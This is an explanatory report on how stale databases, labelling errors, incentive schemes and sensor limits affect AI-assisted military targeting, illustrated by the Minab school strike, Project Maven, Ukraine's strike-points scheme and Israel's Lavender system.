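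The best documented case of a source inventing intelligence is that of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans passed his accounts to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 reports based on them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war. Inspectors found none after the invasion, and in 2011 Janabi told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

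In 2005, a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the failure. American officers had almost no direct contact with Curveball, and the DIA passed on his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. A hundred reports look like a great deal of evidence, even when they all come from one man. Satellite images contradicted him by showing a wall where he said the lorries drove in and out. But the analysts trusted him so much that they speculated the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

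The commission also described a second informant who had spoken of mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the DIA warned in a separate notice that he was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the main US intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons that October.

### MIDB and its delayed successor

The DIA also runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the main US reference database on foreign forces, bases and other installations. According to *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the US Congress, hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems connect to it. These systems include the tools US forces use to select and prepare targets.

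Staff largely update MIDB by hand. It cannot use machine learning or other automation, and in 2020 it no longer had room for all the information that forces needed. It also holds no publicly available information, so a school can have a website, a business directory listing and a name on a street map without any of this reaching the database.

In 2018 the DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It is supposed to take in sound, text, images and signals automatically, add public sources, and track enemy units as they move. The DIA planned to run both databases side by side during the transition, with no significant upgrades to the old one, so any delay to MARS would leave forces relying on the old database for longer.

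MARS could also create new errors. Only certain defence organisations may change a MIDB record, whereas the DIA wanted anyone in defence intelligence to be able to add to or update MARS. More people could then correct mistakes or introduce them, and GAO found it unclear how the agency would check all the new entries promptly. GAO also warned that the technology for validating the automated parts in a way analysts could understand was immature. The military's Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three older targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million.

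Six years later MARS is in use, but the full changeover is years behind schedule. A non-public targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still names MIDB as the authoritative source, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

The doctrine also makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. The two lists are not independent safeguards, because the same mistake can cause errors in both. If a record describes a school as a naval building, the school may appear on the target list and will probably be missing from the no-strike list.

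### How quickly records go out of date

A record can be correct on the day somebody writes it and become wrong without anyone touching it. The rate depends on how often places change their use. Nobody has published such a rate for military targets, so assume for illustration that 2 percent of sites change each year, that none change back, and that nobody updates the records. The share still correct after n years is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, and the share that is wrong is

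1 − 0.98ⁿ.

After seven years this comes to 1 − 0.868, or about 13 percent.

| Age of the records | Share wrong (assuming 2% change a year) | Wrong records per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 20 |
| 3 years | 6% | 59 |
| 7 years | 13% | 132 |
| 10 years | 18% | 183 |
| 20 years | 33% | 332 |

Many of these errors would do little harm, such as listing a military warehouse as the barracks it used to be. The dangerous errors are missed changes from military to civilian use, which are probably much rarer. Real rates of change also vary, and a compound in a growing town may change faster than a missile silo in a desert.

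But the ages in the table are realistic. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some US targeting data for low-priority places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

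Both efforts began when war already seemed possible or had started. That makes some sense, because an army can't keep reviewing every building in the world and usually doesn't know where it will fight next. But as a result, records are likely to be oldest where a war begins unexpectedly, and analysts must then correct them in the weeks when commanders most want targets.

### The strike on the school in Minab

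On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon has investigated but had not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what is known about the decisions behind the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, some of whom were involved in the investigation. The changes to the site are better established, because commercial satellites photographed them.

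In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a later Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the walls and entrances were finished no later than 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

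In 2019 a US intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database, and the remark never reached military commanders. At least two systems for comments on imagery have lacked such a link. The analyst may not have had authority to change the official record, since MIDB restricts who can do so, but officials have not explained why it wasn't changed. Others reviewed the same building several more times in the following years without updating the database.

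In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had little time to settle its targets. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises a CNN report. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which was reasonable because a missile launcher may move within the hour. But they left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified, even though a building's use can change.

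The software staff used to prepare targets displayed alerts that some records needed to be rechecked. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and believed the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The site then went into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, which Air Force Times says include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It can also suggest targets and weapons. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff using Maven did much of the work of listing targets in minutes. The school became a recommended target for the first day.

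Several people could still have stopped the strike. US doctrine includes an optional step called vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step before the first day of a campaign, and Centcom did vet targets before the war. If officials vetted the school, they missed the change. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Officials do not know whether the specialists would have raised questions about the site.

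The missiles struck around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began, according to the provincial governor's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The two Tomahawk missiles that hit the school and its grounds killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

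The age of the record also matters legally, because an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). United Nations investigators later concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that nobody will ever be able to establish what happened.

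Part of the Pentagon knew much sooner. Associated Press (2026) quotes a US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Cohen reports that two rounds of damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. The third round, in which DIA analysts normally study all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation replaced it. Others said that Centcom had withheld its interviews with the people involved, which contained information that could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran. O'Connor counts 13,000 targets struck in the first month.

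An Air Force general from outside Centcom submitted the report on the Iran school strike in April. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the elections. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

### Old records, haste or software?

Officials and former officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the people who build target lists. By this account, analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images, and they missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Even a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up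 the school. If the list had identified the building as a school, Centcom would have removed it.

Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software that compares old and new pictures might well have detected the wall. But reviewers usually send a fixed target to such software only after they notice something odd themselves, and a reviewer who trusts an old record has little reason to send the target.

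The New York Times reported that the targeting officials were using images last updated seven years earlier. Those images would date from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the play markings had appeared. They probably showed a school, so their age cannot fully explain the mistake. The officials may have used the images to locate the building and relied on the record to identify its use. Human Rights Watch cites a report that Centcom officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, which would fit this explanation.

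Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blame the old data, and overreliance on AI as well. They told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Software that brings together 150 inputs may easily seem to compare them too. On this account, Maven passed on a classification that people had made years earlier. It did not mistake a school for a base in a picture, so its accuracy at recognising objects is a separate matter.

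A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Even if Palantir is right about its obligations, officers may have relied on a check that nobody had agreed to build.

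CNN's account puts more of the blame on commanders. If they saw alerts about old records and went ahead, they did not need a warning from Maven to know that the data were stale. Both accounts can be true, since junior staff may have expected the software to catch errors while their superiors knew the records were old and accepted the risk.

The alerts also had a weakness, because they showed only that a record was old, as much of the list was, and not whether it was wrong. At the assumed rate of 2 percent a year, 82 of every 100 ten-year-old records would still be correct. Commanders who ignored such an alert would usually have been lucky, but they could not tell from it which 18 sites had changed.

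The outdated record is the best-supported cause. All the accounts include it, and correcting it at any time in the previous decade would probably have saved the school. Haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven explain why nobody caught the error in the final days. Faster targeting also leads to more strikes based on old errors, even if the software adds none. In the illustration above, a command that strikes 100 sites using seven-year-old records will hit about 13 whose use has changed, and one that strikes 1,000 will hit about 132. The second command will also have less time to examine each site. Defense One concludes from the strike that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate the steps.

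Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

### Checks added to Maven since the strike

Palantir has since built such features. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the checks have already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many anomalies the checks caught or missed, or how many false alarms they raised.

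How much the software helps depends on which sources it can compare. If it has only the official record and the old pictures filed with it, it may find no inconsistency in a wrong entry. At Minab, the evidence that contradicted the entry was an analyst's remark in another tool and information on the public internet. Linking the tools would help the software find such remarks, and the revised targeting doctrine calls for shared data in place of local databases. To make use of public information, some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with sources such as Google Maps. In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a project along these lines that uses AI agents.

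Public sources can be manipulated. If a school's name on a public map were enough to remove a target, an army could protect its barracks by adding false schools to the map. The experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggest that a mismatch should prompt a person to look again, which avoids this problem but takes time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 132 of 1,000 seven-year-old records are wrong, and that the software flags 90 percent of the wrong records and, by mistake, 10 percent of the correct ones. It will flag 119 wrong records and 87 correct ones, 206 in all, and miss 13 wrong ones. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each flagged record, the work takes 103 hours, or about ten hours for a team of ten. That is far quicker than reviewing all 1,000 by hand, but Maven can assemble a list in minutes, and in February commanders in a hurry overrode the alerts they already had.

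## How do human judgements enter sensor data?

The satellite pictures of the school in Minab were accurate, but what people had recorded about the building was wrong. Target recognition models depend on the same kind of judgement, made millions of times when people label their training images. Annotators usually draw a box around an object and then choose a category for it. They can overlook the object, draw the box badly or choose the wrong category, and some of these mistakes are much more common than others.

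### Who draws the boxes

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Pentagon innovation unit and the NGA built a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects in 60 categories. The annotators trained on correct and incorrect examples, then worked in a single facility. Each took one general category, such as trucks, and marked every instance in a square kilometre. When they could not tell a cargo truck from a utility truck, they recorded only "truck". They skipped anything less than about 20 percent visible. They were supposed to box each building in a dense cluster separately, but sometimes drew one box around the whole group.

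Annotation rules affect what a model learns. Training software usually treats everything outside the boxes annotators draw as background. If annotators skip a tank because trees cover most of it, the software penalizes the model for finding that tank.

Annotators on xView checked each other's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates and unfinished tiles. Experts then labelled six tiles from each of four batches for comparison. To pass, a batch had to match the experts on at least 75 percent of its boxes and include at least 95 percent of the objects they had marked. A batch could therefore pass with one box in four wrong by the experts' standard, though the actual error rate may have been much lower.

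### How annotators settle disagreements

Several people often label the same image, so projects need a way to combine their answers. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, compared two methods. They asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs of Israel's Negev desert. Some teams of three decided by majority vote. In others, the second and third members corrected the first member's work in turn.

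Under every arrangement, the students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Voting produced fewer false panels than successive correction, but teams missed about as many panels as individuals did. Six students had professional experience, averaging 22 months, but performed no better than the rest.

If the students had overlooked panels independently, voting should have reduced the misses. When each of three people has an 80 percent chance of spotting a panel, the chance that at least two spot it is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90 percent. The lack of improvement suggests that the students tended to overlook the same panels, perhaps those in shade or against ground of a similar colour. The experiment was small, though, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

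*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger project, in which 187 annotators, nearly all of them school pupils, graded damage to buildings after hurricanes and other disasters. One reviewer checked each image, and a committee then discussed the labels and made the final decision.

| Source of image | Approximate width of one pixel on the ground | First labels the committee changed | Labels the committee changed after one review |
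|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | Unknown (first labels not kept) | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 36.95% | 20.86% |

These figures measure disagreement with the committee, which never inspected the buildings on the ground. The three sources also covered different disasters and had different annotators, so image sharpness may not explain all of the gap.

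The reviewers' main weakness was approving labels they should have changed. The committee accepted 77 percent of their changes to satellite labels, but it also changed 20 percent of the satellite labels they had approved. A reviewer who sees a plausible label on a blurred roof may have little reason to question it.

Suggested answers can have a similar effect. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people judge each object in four well-known collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. Each person saw a proposed category based on an earlier annotator's mark. In some collections the proposal made people more likely to choose that category, while in one the effect was weak or absent. The researchers kept the spread of answers rather than only the most common one. If eight of 11 people say "truck" and three say "bus",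 a model can learn that the picture is ambiguous, which a single label would hide.

### Random slips and shared mistakes

Some labelling mistakes are close to random, such as a slip of the mouse or a guess about a blurred shape. Others are systematic, even when no adversary has falsified the labels. Annotators may all follow the same bad rule, or all look at an image that doesn't show the detail they need.

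Overlooked objects are the clearest example of a systematic mistake. Penquitt and colleagues found that missing boxes were the main label error in all four image collections, while wrong categories were rare. In COCO, a popular collection of everyday photographs, the number of missing boxes equalled 44 percent of the number originally drawn. This fell to 7 percent when the researchers counted only larger objects whose category annotators clearly agreed on, so most of the missing objects were small or doubtful. These are not military images, but vehicles seen from high altitude are often small too.

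An image's limits can also bias labels in one direction. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three hurricanes. The labels disagreed for at least 29 percent of the buildings, and the satellite labels generally showed less damage. When a building's drone label was "major damage", its satellite label was "minor damage" or "no damage" more than twice as often as it was "major damage".

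Labels from different satellite pictures of the same building disagreed only 7 percent of the time, so a developer who checked them only against each other would have found them fairly consistent. Drone pictures, however, often led to a different label. The drone labels may also be wrong, since nobody compared either set with ground inspections. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, mislabelled drone images led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired.

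### How wrong labels distort a test score

Wrong labels can make a good model look bad or a bad one look perfect. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures, each showing either a tank or a lorry, and a model identifies 950 of them correctly. Annotators have mislabelled 100 pictures at random. Of the model's 950 correct answers, 855 match the label and 95 count as mistakes because the label is wrong. Of its 50 wrong answers, five happen to match a wrong label. The score is 860 out of 1,000, or 86 percent. In general, with two categories,

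score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

where a is the share of pictures the model gets right (0.95) and e is the share of wrong labels (0.10).

Suppose the 100 labels are wrong because annotators labelled every lorry under camouflage netting "tank". They made the same mistake in the training pictures, and a second model has learned to repeat it. This model matches all 1,000 labels and scores 100 percent, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose it, even though it is right about only 900 pictures and is the worse model.

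This reversal may be uncommon in practice. When Penquitt and colleagues retested models with better labels, the scores changed considerably but the ranking stayed largely the same. The risk is greatest when one model has learned a labelling habit that another has not. Developers can guard against it by including test images whose contents they know independently, such as pictures of their own lorries under netting.

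### Ukraine's labelled battlefield video

In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let developers in allied countries train models on its annotated frames. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the platform does not give them direct access to sensitive information. This protects Ukrainian positions and tactics, but developers who cannot freely inspect the footage will find it harder to spot bad labels.

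More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders told the outlet that the quality of battlefield data varied widely. One, who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said good labels matter far more than a good model. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems also stressed quantity, saying its AI has trained on "millions" of videos. Both can be right, because a large collection helps to average out random labelling errors, but not the errors caused by a bad rule that all the annotators follow.

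Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reports that a system trained on this data detects about 70 percent of enemy targets in live video. If human annotators counted the targets, that figure doesn't account for any they missed. Suppose 100 vehicles were in view, annotators noticed 80, and the model found 56 of those 80 and none of the others. The model would score 70 percent despite finding only 56 percent of the vehicles.

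Private companies also supply Ukrainian footage. Hubina, in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, reports that the American labelling firm Enabled Intelligence began offering a collection in June 2026, but its chief executive did not say where the footage came from. Without knowing the source, a customer can check whether a bounding box fits a vehicle, but not which units filmed the scenes or what they left out.

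### Points for filmed strikes

Some of Ukraine's video comes from the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, a scheme that rewards units with equipment for verified strikes. About 95 percent of drone units take part, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), and the verified videos form a dataset that developers use to train AI models. Anything that influences which strikes units film and submit can therefore influence the models.

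The government changes the rewards to influence which targets units attack. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister: "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes". The reward for killing a Russian soldier rose from two points to six, and later to 12. According to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026), the ministry announced in December 2026 that short-range air-defence units would get five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered drone as for a propeller-driven one.

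These changes probably alter the mix of footage. After officials raised the points value of soldiers, units had more reason to film and submit attacks on infantry than on armour. Russian tactics were also changing, with vehicles pulling back and small groups advancing on foot, so the points cannot be the only cause of the shift. A model trained on such videos may still reflect Ukraine's priorities as well as what the Russian army has in the field.

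The scheme also favours successes over failures, which could distort the government's planned use of the results to compare weapons. Suppose one type of drone hits its target on 30 of 40 flights and another on 60 of 200. If units submit only the hits, the second type appears in twice as many videos, even though its success rate is 30 percent and the first type's is 75 percent.

Rewards can also bias the labels. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, citing The Times, reports that units earn eight points for a wounded soldier and 12 for a dead one, and 20 for a damaged tank and 40 for a destroyed one. A unit thus gains if a motionless soldier counts as dead or a smoking tank as destroyed. The new bonus for jet-powered drones creates a similar incentive to label a drone as jet-powered when the video is too blurred to show its engine.

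### How officials verify a strike

A unit must support its claim with at least two videos before officials award any points, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In one case, an attack drone filmed a soldier until the picture cut out, and a surveillance drone then filmed the body. Analysts in Kyiv study thousands of strikes a day and classify each as "hit" or "destroyed". One told the BBC that artillery is the hardest to judge because Russian troops hide it so well.

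A second camera makes a strike harder to fake and shows what happened after the first camera's footage ended, but it may not establish whether a motionless man is dead or which of two units disabled a vehicle. The analysts also work for an organisation with an interest in the results. UNITED24 Media reports that Brave1, the government body that runs the equipment marketplace, took over verification in 2025. That interest doesn't mean the analysts are lenient, but independent auditors could test their decisions more convincingly.

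Public evidence of inflated claims is thin. Dymytro, a soldier, told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and sometimes attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points. One man's complaint cannot show how common these practices are, and the BBC received mixed opinions of the scheme after contacting more than a dozen units. Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish military analysis organisation, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's figures for Russian casualties are difficult to confirm exactly. The figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to the front.

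The practices Dymytro described could damage training data without any faked video. If two units submitted the same strike, one copy could end up in the training set and the other in the test set, which could inflate the model's test score. Footage of repeated attacks on disabled vehicles would be genuine, but unless annotators marked the vehicles as already disabled, a model could learn to treat wrecks as worthwhile targets.

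A more dramatic story, about a market in faked strike videos, was Russian disinformation. Russian Telegram channels and automated accounts circulated a video alleging that Ukrainian soldiers got stock and AI-generated clips from a site called StrikeVidMarket and uploaded them for points. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption”* reports that no working site of that name could be found. Detection software gave a 99.3 percent probability that the narrator's voice was AI-generated. The story first appeared on a channel impersonating a Ukrainian brigade. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has its own interest in the matter, but the missing website is strong evidence against the story.

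Ukraine already has the video it needs for a better check on selective reporting. Delta, the military's digital map, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence (*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*). A random sample of attack flights from those streams would include misses as well as hits. Annotators who did not know the point values or which unit filmed each flight could label the sample, and officials could compare their labels with the ones that earned points.

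### Labels on people in Israel's Lavender system

Labelling a person as a fighter is harder than labelling a vehicle as a tank. An inspector can confirm that a vehicle is a tank by examining it up close, but whether someone belongs to an armed group depends partly on how an army defines membership.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how the Israeli military has used machine learning for such judgements. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the Lavender system was trained on the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then used to find people with similar characteristics. According to them, it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a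 militant. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a system of this kind, without naming Lavender, and suggests clues such as frequent changes of phone or address.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its members "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely". The team's training examples included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If this is right, the model learned to treat civil defence workers' calling patterns as signs of militancy. It would then tend to give high scores to civilians with similar patterns, even if they were not in the training data.

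According to the officers, the definition of "operative" also varied in use, and at times it included police officers and civil defence workers. One officer said that commanders demanded more targets and that on days with too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. The officers put the number of people marked at up to 37,000, but said it changed constantly with the threshold.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes a statement in which the military said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military told +972 that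 its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, but the officers said that in the first weeks of the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target and checked only that it was a man.

Neither side has published the training data or the scores, so outsiders cannot check the claim about loose labels. But the military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of the signals intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the military had used it in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

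### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

Even with perfect labels, a model that searches for a rare kind of person can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 100 of them fighters, and a classifier correctly classifies 90 percent of the fighters and 90 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 fighters and 990 people who are not fighters.

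| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other residents | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 1,080 people, but only 90 of them, about 8 percent, are fighters. This is an example of the base-rate problem, because other residents so outnumber fighters that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fighters do.

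The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had already marked and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The equivalent figure in the table, the share of flagged residents who are fighters, is 8 percent. To reach 90 percent in the same town while still finding 90 fighters, a classifier could wrongly flag only ten of the 9,900 other residents, or about one in a thousand.

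A 10 percent error rate across all 37,000 people would still have meant 3,700 wrongly flagged. The rate may not have applied to them all, because an error rate measured at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at a lower one. Suppose the better classifier flags 100 people, 90 of them fighters, and the army then lowers the threshold and adds 200 more, including five fighters. Now only 95 of the 300, or 32 percent, are fighters. The check also depended on what the staff counted as a link to Hamas. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have marked the flagging of a civil defence worker as correct.

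Checking that a target is male would help only a little. If half of the 990 wrongly flagged residents in the table were women and all 90 fighters were men, the check would still leave 495 wrongly flagged men alongside the fighters. An analyst with other evidence, such as a reliable witness or footage of the person carrying a weapon, could remove far more. Rechecking the same phone records would be less useful, because the calls that led the model to flag a civil defence worker would look just as suspicious to the analyst.

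## How can images and video mislead a model?

Careful labelling cannot restore details that the camera did not record. An optical camera measures the light a scene reflects, and a thermal infrared camera measures the radiation warm objects give off. A model infers what an object is from patterns of brightness, which change with the weather, the time of day, the camera's position and anything an enemy does to the object's surface.

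### What cameras can and cannot record

The first limit is resolution, which determines how many pixels an object covers. A tank hull is about 6.9 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. Seen from directly above, it covers about 27,600 pixels in a drone picture where each pixel is 3 centimetres wide on the ground, about 276 in a sharp commercial satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, and about three in an image with 3-metre pixels.

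Objects in Maven's drone footage were sometimes very small, Katrina Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a shopping basket, but the early models could not. In one case Microsoft, which supplied some of the models, dropped finer categories and kept only "people" and "vehicles". A model with two categories makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot distinguish men from children, which was one of the project's aims.

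Similar vehicles can be hard to tell apart in images. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. The two Russian tanks have similar hulls, so the only visible difference may be a few pixels on the turret.

Viewing angle matters as much as sharpness. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental model that learned to recognise a missile from pictures taken at a slant. It did well on similar pictures, but it was right only about 25 percent of the time on images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead. Its confidence scores had implied about 90 percent accuracy on those images.

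Other conditions cause errors in different ways:

| Condition | Effect on the picture | Likely error if the training pictures lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Blocks both visible light and heat from the ground | The model detects nothing, and users take the area for empty |
| Smoke | Ordinary smoke blocks visible light more than heat; some military smokes block both | Broken outlines, missed vehicles |
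| Snow | Covers edges and markings, and turns dark ground white | Missed vehicles, wrong types |
| Summer leaves | Hide what a winter picture shows | Missed vehicles along woods and tree lines |
| Low sun | Casts long shadows | Shadows counted as part of an object, or as objects |
| Night | Leaves an optical camera little light; a thermal camera still works but records no paint or colour | A model trained on daylight pictures fails on thermal ones |
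| Weak heat contrast | A parked vehicle reaches the same temperature as the ground, often around dawn and dusk | The vehicle fades out of the thermal picture |

Cloud is the easiest of these to handle, provided the system records "not seen" instead of "nothing there". The others are harder because the model still receives an image to classify. Developers can add snowy or smoky examples to the training data, but the benefit is narrow, according to Jatho and Kroll (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a US Naval Institute essay. A model trained on one kind of distortion, such as rain on the lens, may match or beat people on that kind without improving on any other.

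Most models give a confidence score with each answer, and a low score can be a useful warning. The mapping company Esri describes a model that marked a boat in San Diego Bay as an aircraft. Reviewers looked closer because the object was just outside the airport. After recognising the boat, they saw that the model's confidence had been only 35 percent. General Simpson's missile detector gave no such warning. Models calculate the score from patterns in their training data, so it is least trustworthy on pictures unlike any in that data.

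### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's models. York (2024), in *NYT*, repeats the figures and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The tests used several types of imagery, but the published accounts don't give the test dates, the number of pictures or how often the models reported a tank that wasn't there.

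A model can find most of the targets in an image and still be wrong in most of its detections, because it can also mark objects that aren't targets. If it finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles, 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 percent, are wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began in December 2017. Yet more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early operations in Somalia, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project. The special operators there found the first version useless and disconnected it. False alarms could explain the gap between the two figures, but nobody has published the counts needed to check.

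Maven's performance also depended heavily on location, which a single percentage doesn't show. Its first training footage came mostly from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, puts the success rate at 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

In Ukraine in early 2022, the models' detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, Manson told The Wire China. The models had not learned to recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help judge which targets Ukraine had already destroyed. The Americans then collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and sent them to the companies that made the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson,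 2026) describes how the models began to find vehicles after overnight retraining.

Scores recovered, though Manson does not say how far. The recovery is evidence that much of the failure was distribution shift, which new data can fix. But the models were at their worst in the first days of the invasion, when Ukraine most needed them, and fixing them required photographs of a long line of enemy tanks in the open.

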